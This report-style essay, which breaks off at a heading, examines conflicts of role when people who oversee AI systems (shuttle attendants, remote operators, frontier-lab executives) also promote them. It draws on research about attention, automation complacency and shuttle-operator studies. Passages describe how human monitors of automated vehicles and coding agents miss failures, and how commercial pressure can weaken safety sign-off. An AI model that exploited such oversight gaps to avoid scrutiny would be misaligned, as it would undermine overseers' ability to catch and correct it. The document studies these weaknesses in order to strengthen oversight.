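# Conflicts of role when AI safety overseers also promote the system they supervise

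## What the double role is and where it occurs

Organisations that run AI systems usually appoint someone to oversee the systems. An attendant may ride in a driverless shuttle to watch for its mistakes, while executives at the largest AI companies decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many of these overseers also have a second job or a stake that depends on the system being popular. They reassure its passengers, teach colleagues to use it, speak for it in public or profit when it sells. Medicine, law and accounting have long had rules for such conflicts. The question is newer in AI, where it arises both for shuttle attendants paid $20 an hour and for chief executives.

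May Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Operations Specialist* advertises one such job in Eden Prairie, near Minneapolis, where the company provides automated vehicles to the local transit agency. The specialist monitors the vehicles in real time, tests software changes, and investigates accident reports and customer complaints. The same person coaches the vehicle operators and deals with the public "as an ambassador for May Mobility's technology". The specialist reports to the site operations manager, and the company calls the post vital to exceeding its customers' expectations. May Mobility's *AV Operations Specialist*, posted in August 2026, lists the same duties apart from some added travel and offers a salary of $50,000 to $55,000 a year.

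So one person may look into a passenger's complaint about a vehicle and explain the vehicle's merits to the public on the same day. This doesn't show that May Mobility's specialists do either task badly, because a job advertisement shows what an employer wants from a post but little about how people do the work.

### The terms

An **overseer** is a person or body whose job is to watch an AI system, judge whether it is safe, or stop it. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* divides the human work around automated machines into six roles: operating the machine, supervising it, making decisions when it asks for them, responding to incidents, standing by, and maintaining it. A supervisor must notice trouble and step in even when the machine has not asked for help. Supervision is therefore hard to combine safely with other work, since a supervisor who looks away may get no reminder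 to look back. Koopman accepts that one person can fill several roles but insists that each role keeps its own responsibilities.

A **promotional role** is any duty to get people to like, use, buy or release the system, or any interest in their doing so. It can be a task, such as giving demonstrations, or just owning shares. A person or body has a **double role** when it oversees a system and also has a promotional role for it.

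A job that combines promoting a system with monitoring it falls outside the definition if the monitoring does not cover safety. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, introduced software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations to more than 4,000 clinicians in four months. An "Outreach and Monitoring Group" reviewed how much clinicians used the tool and promoted its adoption. In the account given by Merlino and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, the group monitored use but not safety, so it was a promoter and not a safety overseer.

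**Stop authority** is the recognised power to halt a system, its training or its release without first getting agreement from those who want it to continue. A shuttle attendant who can reach an emergency stop has this authority only if the employer accepts that the attendant may press it on their own judgement. May Mobility doesn't list a power to halt the service among the specialist's duties, though it may well grant one elsewhere.

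### Two kinds of conflict

In a conflict of duties, two tasks compete for one person's time. When hail struck Beijing in September 2025, the robotaxis of the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over. Yu Fei, a remote assistance worker, had to check that each car had stopped safely and also phone the passengers still inside. In KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Yu recalls the hours spent switching between vehicles and riders on her screens as "tense and incredibly busy". She could not do both tasks at once, but both were for the passengers' good, and neither gave her a reason to overrate the cars.

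It is also not always obvious which duty should give way. *The Impacts of Vehicle Automation on the Public Transportation Workforce* (National Academies, 2022), a report for American transit agencies, describes an attendant on an automated bus who monitors the vehicle and hits the stop button when necessary. The attendant also helps blind passengers find a seat and secures wheelchairs, which are a safety problem too if left loose.

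The fullest account of **conflict of interest** comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a doctor the primary interest is the patient's welfare, and for an overseer of AI it is safety. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues. According to the chapter, most of these are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest. It accepts that rules may reasonably concentrate on money, because money is easier to measure and not because it corrupts more than the others. The non-financial interests therefore matter in a post like May Mobility's, where the ambassador's work may bring no extra pay.

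On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not anybody gives in to it, so saying that an overseer has a conflict of interest describes the post and does not accuse the overseer. Professionals often reply that others should judge them by their decisions. The National Academies committee answered that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and the few who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. It added that motives are even harder to check, partly because a secondary interest can influence people without their knowing it.

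The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of commitment, which concern time and effort. It mostly had in mind employees with outside commitments, but the idea also applies to two tasks for one employer. The May Mobility post contains both kinds of conflict. Public relations work takes time away from the monitoring screens, and a specialist whose employer prizes customer satisfaction has at least a slight reason to interpret an awkward incident generously. A lighter workload would resolve the conflict of commitment but not the conflict of interest.

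### Three forms

The *customer-facing overseer* works among the people who use the system. In *Shuttle Attendant (Autonomous Vehicle Operator)*, an advertisement from the shuttle company Beep for a job in Altamonte Springs, Florida, the attendant is an "onboard ambassador" who helps riders feel comfortable with the technology. The attendant is also the *safety operator*, the person in or near an automated vehicle who must notice its errors and intervene. This means watching the traffic and the vehicle's systems and bringing the shuttle to a safe state when necessary. Beep's *Shuttle Attendant*, which advertises a similar job in Jacksonville, ends with the question "Ready to Champion Autonomous Tech?" Overseers who work remotely may also have both roles. In May Mobility's *Remote Assistance Specialist* (2026), the person monitors vehicles through a data link and also meets guests "as an ambassador".

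The *trainer* may train the AI system or the people who use it. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, trains the system and then tests it for dangers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a structural conflict of interest here, because the company pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own system is too risky to release. They describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Brundage and colleagues are arguing for outside audits, so they have a reason to emphasize this conflict, but it arises from the arrangement itself, however any one company behaves.

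*Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 members of a Swedish radiology department that had adopted software for finding abnormalities in medical images. One radiologist was a "super user" who answered colleagues' questions, discussed possible changes to the tool with them, and passed the results to its manufacturer. A technologist described a doctor who had lectured on the system and promoted it to colleagues. The staff liked this involvement, and another technologist felt secure from the start because doctors had helped introduce the system. Nilsen and colleagues list the radiologists' engagement among the reasons the introduction worked, and they report no harm from it. They also warn that their volunteers may have been keener on AI than the rest of the staff. In addition,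 interviews could not have revealed errors that nobody had noticed.

Combining the two roles can even expose errors. In *Healthcare leaders’ experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage*, a study of Swedish primary care, leaders urged staff both to use an AI tool more and to report its shortcomings. The tool had at first overlooked some patients with mental health conditions, and the same leaders assembled a group of psychologists to improve how it sorted them.

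The *advocate* speaks for a system and can also stop it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the AI company's own rules for catastrophic risk, internal experts draft a report on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then ordinarily make the final decision on development and release. According to Anthropic (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026 was still in force in early December. The chief executive also has products to sell. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company introduced its newest models on 9 November 2026 and the next day began its roadshow, the presentations to investors before a first sale of shares.

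Three weeks later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An advocate can therefore use stop authority against an obvious commercial interest. But a single pause cannot show whether someone with no commercial interest would have called it sooner, later, or not at all.

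### Why organisations combine the roles

The best reason for the double role is that whoever builds or runs a system every day knows where it tends to fail, and outsiders often cannot find out. Brundage and colleagues, who want more outside scrutiny, concede that independent assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to assess the risk. Suppliers also pass their knowledge on to staff. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation of hospitals in England, reports that suppliers commonly trained a few clinicians as super users, who then trained their colleagues. The training included safety rules that human readers should finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's, and that the human reading should take precedence. A clinician who teaches a tool this way both promotes its use and guards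 against its misuse.

Money is a plainer reason. One salary is cheaper than two, and in passenger transport the difference is large because the overseer comes with the vehicle. The National Academies transit report assumes one attendant for every automated bus, where a remote operator might handle several. An agency that already pays for a person on every bus will want that person to answer questions and help with fares too. A second person on board, so that one could do nothing but watch, would wipe out much of what automation might save. (Separation has other costs as well, and cheaper versions exist.)

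Overseers may also promote a system by reassuring its users. In its case study of a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan, Mcity (2018), the university's centre for automated-vehicle research, said that such shuttles "have a future only if they are trusted and used by riders". It put "safety conductors" on board, gave them several roles, and described them as an extra layer of assurance for safe operation. Assurance here covers both making the ride safer, by catching the shuttle's errors, and making it feel safer, by having a conductor in uniform on board. Riders' confidence is worth having if the conductor can catch the errors, but it has little basis if talking to passengers has left the conductor unable to do so.

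### Four routes to harm

To blame an accident on an overseer's double role, an investigator needs a comparison with an overseer who did not also promote the system, or a record that connects the promotion to the failure. This evidence is necessary because the overseer might have missed the hazard even without the second role, or the machine might have acted too fast for the overseer to react. The comparison differs for each of the four ways in which promotion can weaken oversight.

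The promotional task takes the overseer's eyes and attention off the system. Experimenters can test this by having people watch the same automation with and without a second task, then counting what they miss and measuring how late they respond. For road crashes, the equivalent evidence is a recording of where the operator was looking in the seconds before the crash, along with evidence of what distracted them.

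The double role affects judgement when an overseer who has taken the system's side sincerely comes to believe it is safer than the evidence warrants. An experiment can test for this by giving all participants the same evidence, randomly assigning some of them a side, and then paying everyone for accuracy. If those assigned a side still rate the evidence as favouring that side, they are not just saying what suits them.

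**Incentives** create a conflict when the organisation rewards the overseer for the system's use, sales or punctual launch, so that the overseer loses out by giving a warning. From outside, this can look just like biased judgement, because both lead to a favourable report. But unlike an overseer whose judgement is biased, one with the wrong incentives may know that something is wrong. Good evidence of an incentive problem would be a change in what overseers report after their pay or reporting line (the chain of people who direct, pay, promote and can dismiss them) changes, while the system stays the same.

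A problem of **authority** arises when the overseer sees the danger and judges it correctly, but cannot order a stop or can do so only with consequences that few would accept. The evidence for this is in records of particular decisions that show who asked for a halt, who could refuse it, how long the system went on running, and what happened afterwards to the person who asked. A long period without any stops proves little, because it could mean either that the system is safe or that overseers have learned not to ask.

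## Attention: watching a system while doing something else

An overseer's job gets harder as the system gets better. If a self-driving shuttle brakes for no reason every few minutes, its attendant stays busy and soon learns to recognize trouble. If it errs once in several months, the attendant spends almost every shift waiting for something that doesn't happen. Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1940s and found that people do it poorly even when they have no other duties. A fair test of the double role therefore has to measure how much a second task adds to this difficulty.

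### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well radar operators kept up their watch. His test used a large, clock-like dial whose pointer jumped forward about once a second. At rare, irregular moments the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. The test typically lasted two hours, but radar operators lost 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency after only 30 minutes. Mackworth's findings led to much shorter shifts. Psychologists now call the decline in detection over a long watch the **vigilance decrement**.

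Watching a machine drive is tiring too. The experiments in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared supervising a self-driving vehicle with driving by hand. Participants felt sleepier when they supervised, and they reacted more slowly and had more lapses on an alertness test afterwards. Music lessened many of these effects, which complicates the case against second tasks, since a light one may keep an overseer awake. But music doesn't require a reply, and the listener can keep looking at the road.

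People also miss more targets when the targets are rare, which is called the **low-prevalence effect**. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target that appeared 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. The searchers missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks at well below 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by game players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. The players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% for items that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's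 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Experts, too, can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months. The hospital's readers missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

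These percentages don't carry over to vehicles, because someone searching a still image decides when to stop looking, whereas an attendant watches a moving scene in which a hazard may catch the eye by itself. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, because drivers also notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare, according to research reviewed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

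Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think searchers give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Others think searchers press the "absent" button out of habit and would correct themselves if they could. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested a third explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. For a quarter of the displays, they then reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The experimenters controlled how rare the targets were but relied on participants' own reports of mind wandering, so the causal claim is less secure than the link. If the causal claim holds, an overseer with no promotional duties will still drift off at times, and removing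 those duties will recover only part of the lost attention.

### Over-reliance and the second task

**Over-reliance**, also called automation complacency, is a separate problem in which people check an automated system less than they should because it has been working well. The experiments most relevant to the double role come from aviation psychology. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple computer flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

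For some participants the routine caught the same proportion of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose routine kept changing. A constant routine apparently gave people no reason to keep checking it, even when it performed poorly throughout.

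In a second experiment, participants had only to monitor the automated routine. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The automation therefore produced complacency only in people who had other tasks as well. Those tasks seem to have made people ration their attention and give less of it to whatever seemed to work without supervision, rather than simply taking a fixed share of it from everyone.

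An attendant who talks to passengers while a shuttle drives itself has a similar choice to make. But the other tasks for participants in the flight simulation were steering and managing fuel, which also mattered for safety, and none of them had to praise the autopilot. The automation also failed many times in each half-hour session. The results therefore don't show that a full-time watcher would stay alert through an eight-hour shift with no failures, and Mackworth's results suggest otherwise.

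In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research done since. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong recommendation or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Training and instructions did not prevent that either. Telling attendants to "stay vigilant" is therefore unlikely to help much if their employer also gives them a tour to conduct at the same time.

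Recent research has moved from autopilots to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. Oversight of these systems still depends heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific mistakes the agent might have made, so they felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

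The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also oversaw agents that wrote code. Several said they checked work more carefully after seeing or hearing about a failure. They checked less when they were short of time, when the stakes were low, or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect quickly. Of these conditions, time pressure is the most similar to having a second job, though the finding rests partly on people's own accounts. The effect of visible failures is consistent with the 1993 results, in which people watched more closely when the automation's performance kept changing.

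Managers can't easily tell from a system's accuracy how much time its oversight needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A manager who looked only at accuracy might ask each system's overseer to run the same number of demonstrations, leaving one with too little time for checking.

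*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing also erodes the skills that oversight needs. People who seldom do the work themselves lose the familiarity they would need to step in during a rare emergency. The argument draws on earlier research on automation, not a new experiment. If the argument is right, overseers will need regular practice at the task itself as well as freedom from promotional work.

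### Talking to passengers

For an overseer who also deals with customers, the second task is mostly conversation. Many studies have measured how conversation affects drivers, who also have to watch while they talk. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (2018) pooled 93 studies with 4,382 participants. Talking on a phone, handheld or hands-free, slowed drivers' reactions, made them miss more of what they were supposed to detect, and led to more collisions. Talking to a passenger had effects of a similar size, rated as moderate in the analysis.

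In a 2008 experiment, by contrast, Frank Drews, Monisha Pasupathi and David Strayer put pairs of friends in a driving simulator, with one driving and the other either in the passenger seat or on the phone. The driver had to leave the motorway at a rest area. About half of the drivers on the phone missed the exit, compared with roughly one in eight of those talking to a passenger. Recordings showed that pairs who shared the car talked more about the traffic, and that both people's speech became simpler when the driving got harder, which may explain the difference. Unlike a caller, a passenger can see the road, and so can stop talking at the right moment or point out the exit.

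This protection is unreliable. In the same year, Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008), in *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger*, found that people drove worst when talking to a normal passenger. They suggested that the conversation topic (holidays) and the participants' casual attitude might have affected the result. The two experiments also measured different things, and a passenger who remembers the exit helps with navigation but may not improve reaction time. It seems that a passenger can help a driver but often distracts as much as a caller does.

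Conversation mainly harms drivers' reactions to events, and reacting to events is nearly the whole of a safety operator's job. The harm to lane-keeping, which is small in any case, doesn't matter to someone who isn't steering. Steering also keeps a driver's attention returning to the road, while an attendant on a smoothly running shuttle can finish an anecdote without any immediate penalty. In a questionnaire reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, people said they talked to fellow travellers about as often with the automation on as when driving by hand, but only 62% said they always monitored the road with it on, compared with 79% when driving themselves.

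Shuttle riders would probably help an attendant less than the passenger helped the driver in the 2008 experiment. That passenger was a friend who sat facing the road and knew what the driver had to do. Shuttle riders are mostly strangers who may be facing sideways and may not know that the attendant has anything to watch for. Those who have come to learn about the technology will also ask questions that take some thought to answer. The experiments support the claim that conversation is likely to slow the attendant's response and that riders can't be relied on to make up for it, but they don't show how many hazards the attendant would miss.

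### An illustration: long and short conversations

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the length of each distraction matters as well as the total time spent distracted. Suppose a response works only within *T* seconds after a hazard appears, and the overseer needs *r* seconds to react after looking up. The overseer must then look up within *T* − *r* seconds after the hazard appears. Suppose also that the overseer spends a share *p* of the time in conversations, each lasting exactly *L* seconds, and doesn't look at the road until the conversation ends.

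A hazard that appears at a random moment falls within a conversation with probability *p*. It is equally likely to fall at any point in that conversation, so the time left until the overseer looks up can be anything from zero to *L*. The overseer misses the hazard if that time is longer than *T* − *r*. This gives

chance of a miss = *p* × (1 − (*T* − *r*)/*L*), when *L* is greater than *T* − *r*,

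and zero otherwise. The formula applies only if *T* is at least as long as *r*, because no overseer can catch a hazard that leaves less time than a reaction takes.

If an overseer talks 30% of the time (*p* = 0.3), a hazard leaves 4 seconds to respond, and the overseer's reaction time is 1.5 seconds, the overseer has 2.5 seconds to spare.

| Length of each conversation | Chance of missing the hazard |
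|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 |
| 4 seconds | about 11% |
| 8 seconds | about 21% |
| 16 seconds | about 25% |

In every row the overseer spends the same share of the shift talking. With eight-second conversations the chance of a miss is about 21%, but with two-second replies it is zero, because the overseer always looks up in time. Halving the total talk but keeping eight-second conversations would reduce the risk only to about 10%. An employer who limits only the minutes of talk per hour therefore leaves the length of each conversation uncontrolled. But brief replies are safe only if hazards develop slowly enough. If the hazard left 3 seconds instead of 4, two-second replies would carry a 7.5% risk.

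Some of the formula's omissions make it too pessimistic. Real attendants glance at the road while they talk, and may hear a horn or notice movement at the edge of their vision. They may also stop talking near a busy junction, whereas the formula assumes hazards and conversations are unrelated.

Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. It assumes that an overseer who isn't talking sees everything, contrary to research on vigilance and rare targets. It assumes that the overseer looks properly at the road between conversations, though a second passenger may start talking as soon as the first stops. It also assumes that the overseer reacts as quickly after a conversation as at any other time. Research on drivers who take over from automation, summarised in *ELI*, indicates that they may respond quickly but poorly if they haven't yet understood the traffic. If understanding the scene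 took one more second, the risk of missing a hazard that occurs would rise from 21% to about 24% with eight-second conversations. The risk of an accident on a given trip also depends on how often hazards arise and whether the machine deals with them itself.

### Quiet periods

American regulations forbid airline flight crew to perform any duty during a critical phase of flight unless the safe operation of the aircraft requires it. Pilots call this the **sterile cockpit** rule. It is section 121.542 of the federal aviation regulations, *Flight crewmember duties*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. Critical phases include taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Among the duties that safety does not require, the rule lists calls to order galley supplies, payroll paperwork and "announcements made to passengers promoting the air carrier".

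Regulators thus recognised decades ago that promotion could interfere with watching. They prohibited airlines from requiring such duties in a critical phase, and crew members from performing them. A pilot who stays silent during the descent is following the law, so the airline can't treat the silence as poor customer service. The crew may still promote the airline outside the critical phases, so the rule only limits when they can act in both roles.

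The evidence for the rule comes from accidents. Ready For Takeoff's *Sterile Cockpit*, an episode of a flying podcast, traces the rule to the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 in 1974. According to Aviatize's *Sterile Cockpit Rule*, 72 people died in that crash, and the Federal Aviation Administration introduced the rule in 1981 after investigators found that non-essential talk had contributed to crew errors. The talk was ordinary chat between pilots, not promotion. Accident records can show that talk accompanied errors, but measuring how many errors the rule has since prevented would require a comparable group of crews flying without it. Crews also don't always obey the rule. American investigators listed unnecessary cockpit conversation among the contributing factors in two later crashes, Comair Flight 5191 in 2006 and Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009.

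In the formula, a sterile period reduces *p* to zero when *T* is likely to be short. This works well for aircraft because pilots know in advance when they will take off and land, but a shuttle in town traffic can meet a hazard almost anywhere. Its operator could still forbid conversation at junctions, at crossings and when the shuttle is pulling away from a stop, and let the attendant answer questions while it is standing still. On a route with few quiet stretches, though, this rule might leave almost no time for the ambassador's work, and the employer would have to hire someone else to do it.

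### Planted faults

An employer can also find out how much an overseer notices by inserting known faults and counting how many the overseer catches. Airports in many countries do this with a system called Threat Image Projection. As Becker and colleagues describe it, the system adds a fictitious image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

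Planted targets may also improve detection. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays, 10% of which contained the target. Adding 50 test displays, each containing a target and followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without causing more false alarms. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

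But the benefit depended on which targets the experimenters planted. When people searched for two targets, a T and an O, and the tests contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. The tests drew their eyes towards features of the planted target without making them search more thoroughly. A shuttle company that tests its attendants only with a simulated pedestrian may therefore teach them to look for pedestrians without making them better at noticing a vehicle drifting out of its lane.

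Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms, which on a shuttle would mean needless emergency stops. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen. Rewards can also help people find rare targets, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity influenced search more than reward did when the two conflicted.

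The case for planted faults is stronger when the aim is measurement, because the company knows how many faults there were, which it can't know in everyday operation, and can count how many the overseer missed. A company could plant similar faults on runs where the attendant talks to passengers and on runs where the attendant only watches, then compare the detection rates. It would have to plant them sparingly, as Evans and colleagues did in their nine months at the hospital, because an attendant who came to expect faults would catch more of them than on an ordinary day. It would also have to plant them safely, for example in a simulator or on a closed track, because a real steering fault on a public road would endanger the passengers even if the attendant caught it.

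## Attendants and safety drivers in automated vehicles

Researchers who study shuttle attendants have mostly interviewed them and ridden along with them. These methods work well for learning what the job involves, but poorly for judging how well people do it. Accident investigators can use cameras and vehicle logs to reconstruct what an attendant did second by second, but only when something has gone wrong.

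### One operator, six roles

For *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* (2022), researchers visited the German towns of Kelheim and Kronach, where small automated buses ran on short routes. They interviewed five operators, three of whom they also observed on board for a total of 12 hours, and 25 passengers after their rides. In addition, 40 people filled in an online questionnaire. German law treats the operator as a technical supervisor who monitors the automation and takes over in an emergency, but the researchers saw operators fill six roles in practice.

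| Role | What the operators did |
|---|---|
| Traffic controller and road safety educator | Waved hesitant drivers past, and asked people not to park in the bus's path |
| Technician | Cleaned sensors, cleared small obstacles and sent fault records to the manufacturer |
| "Driver" | Watched the traffic, and steered with a joystick when the bus got stuck |
| Psychologist | Calmed nervous passengers |
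| Informant | Explained sudden stops and answered questions about the technology |
| Supervisor | Told passengers to fasten their seat belts and not to eat or drink |

The word "psychologist" came from an operator who liked to ask passengers whether it was their first time on the autonomous bus and, when they said yes, reply "me too". Most passengers were tourists who had never ridden in an automated vehicle, and all the operators stressed how much their presence mattered to anxious passengers.

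In the questionnaire, 55% of respondents saw informing passengers as the operator's central role, 22.5% saw it as supervising, and nobody mentioned surveillance. These answers support the worry that riders may not know that the attendant has a more urgent task than talking to them. They don't quite show that the public thinks nobody needs to watch the road, because a "supervisor" in this study was someone who gave passengers instructions, and respondents may have taken "surveillance" to mean watching the passengers. The respondents may also not represent the public, since half were 24 or younger and the researchers recruited some through a university newsletter.

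Many of the passengers' questions also came at an awkward time. The sensors were so sensitive that the buses often braked for no good reason, and passengers would ask the operator why while the operator was trying to work out what had happened and get the bus moving again. The danger was limited because the bus had stopped, but an operator who restarts it halfway through an explanation has to attend to both the passenger and the bus.

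According to the companies that ran the buses, the operators drove manually about half the time. So they had far less opportunity to stop paying attention than someone watching a system that almost never fails. The manual driving also confused passengers, one of whom asked what the man was doing in an autonomous bus.

### How to be the vehicle's face

Some employers have openly asked operators to promote the vehicle. In Finland, the *Automated Electric Minibus Operators' Communications Guide* (Åman, Ismailogullari and Rutanen, 2018) suggested answers to eight questions passengers often ask, and repeatedly encouraged operators to develop their own "perfect pitch". One heading reads "Becoming the Face for the Automated Vehicle". Operators might also give interviews, post photographs online and encourage passengers to fill in surveys.

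Safety comes first in the guide, however. An operator who is distracted by talking should tell passengers that their questions will have to wait, and collecting feedback is always a secondary task. The operator also has the final say on board, even if the passenger is a visiting president. The guide therefore allows operators to decline conversation, much as the sterile cockpit rule does for pilots, except that Finnish operators must first notice that they are distracted.

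The suggested answers are also fairly candid. If a passenger asks why there is a driver inside, Åman and colleagues suggest explaining that the vehicle can't yet handle every situation by itself, and advise against replying "Just for safety". An operator who gives the suggested answer still represents the project but also tells passengers why someone needs to watch the road.

### How often the vehicles need help

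Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024), in *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, interviewed nine operators at three sites in and around Hamburg. The researchers describe the operators' role as "ambivalent". Operators had to step in for the automation in many different ways while dealing with passengers, passers-by, control centres and cleaning staff. The German Aerospace Center, where two of the three researchers worked, had earlier taken part in an observation study of 32 rides at the same sites, which shows how often operators had to step in.

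| Site | Rides observed | Time in automated mode | Manual interventions per hour | Share of events that were time-critical | Operators' mental effort (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HafenCity, a new city district | 17 | 51% | 6.4 | 10% | 79 |
| Bergedorf, a suburb | 11 | 61% | 30.0 | 15% | 55 |
| Lauenburg, a small town | 4 | 81% | 22.7 | 7% | 55 |

In Bergedorf, the operators intervened every two minutes on average. The observers recorded 146 events there in about three and a half hours of riding, and a time-critical event occurred roughly every nine minutes. Most events at all three sites were not very dangerous, but an operator in Bergedorf could hardly have given passengers an uninterrupted tour.

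At HafenCity, one operator said that staff usually worked in pairs, where "one takes care of the passenger, the other drives". This is the simplest way to separate the two jobs. Operators there reported the highest mental effort, even though they intervened least often. But the site had its own type of vehicle and many pedestrians and cyclists, so we can't tell from these results whether splitting the work helped. The figures suggest only that the job can remain demanding when a colleague looks after the passengers.

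The operators complained about their equipment far more than about their passengers. In Bergedorf, the screen for approving the shuttle's manoeuvres was beside the door, so operators had to turn away from the road to use it. In Lauenburg, an operator kept hitting the emergency call button by accident with an elbow or shoulder. Operators at both sites had to stand because they couldn't see the traffic properly from a passenger seat.

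American attendants have similar problems. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed a shuttle company's staff in several cities and in its remote operations centre. The attendants had poor seats, kept having to twist round to see what was happening, and had to reach up to an awkwardly placed display. Operations centre staff often had more than ten windows open, and urgent alerts appeared silently in only one of them. The shuttle's emergency call button connected to a support centre overseas rather than the local team.

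Fox and Martelaro asked staff about their dealings with passengers but don't report whether conversation slowed anyone's response. Their findings suggest that an attendant relieved of all ambassador duties could still be looking the wrong way at a critical moment.

### Taking over for the passengers' sake

Looking after passengers can also make an operator intervene more. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed the trainer and all six safety operators from an automated minibus trial in Oxfordshire. The researchers call the operator's role "hybrid". The operators had all the normal duties of a bus driver, and when the automation was on they had to keep the service safe and punctual.

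The bus usually carried two members of staff. One sat in the driving seat while the other assisted and answered passengers' questions, and they swapped every hour or two. When both were on board, nobody had to watch the road and entertain passengers at the same time. But each operator still did both jobs each day, so the arrangement protected their attention without removing any conflict of interest.

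When the bus was empty and traffic was light, the operators let it drive itself for almost the whole route. With passengers on board, they often took over just before places where they expected it to brake hard or swerve, mainly to keep the passengers comfortable and stay on schedule. Concern for passengers made the operators more active, whereas the conversations in the driving experiments distracted drivers. Taking over also made the ride smoother than the automation would have, which may have given passengers too good an impression of it.

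The operators reported these faults to the developer, Fusion Processing, through feedback forms and in conversations with its engineers, who were often on board. One operator explained that pressing the on-screen controls in the wrong order could cause harsh braking, and Fusion fixed the problem. So staff who are proud of a system may still criticise it freely to the people who can improve it.

The operators also came to trust the bus more. During the second phase of the trial, the bus mounted a kerb at a roundabout, and the operator didn't take over immediately because "it usually corrects itself". This may have been a sensible judgement based on weeks of experience or an early sign of complacency, and an interview can't show which. The trial had no safety incidents or near misses in its 12 weeks of service, and none of the operators reported difficulty concentrating.

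Flower and colleagues warn that they did not measure reaction times or track where operators were looking. The operators also had reasons to describe the job favourably, though they did mention problems. The bus company had treated a positive attitude to the trial as a key quality when choosing them, and they were keen to continue after the first phase. The researchers suggest that frequent takeovers, regular breaks and having a colleague on board may all have helped the operators stay alert. By the second phase, most operators felt they no longer needed the colleague, and the company agreed to let them choose whether to work alone.

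### Passenger work that isn't promotion

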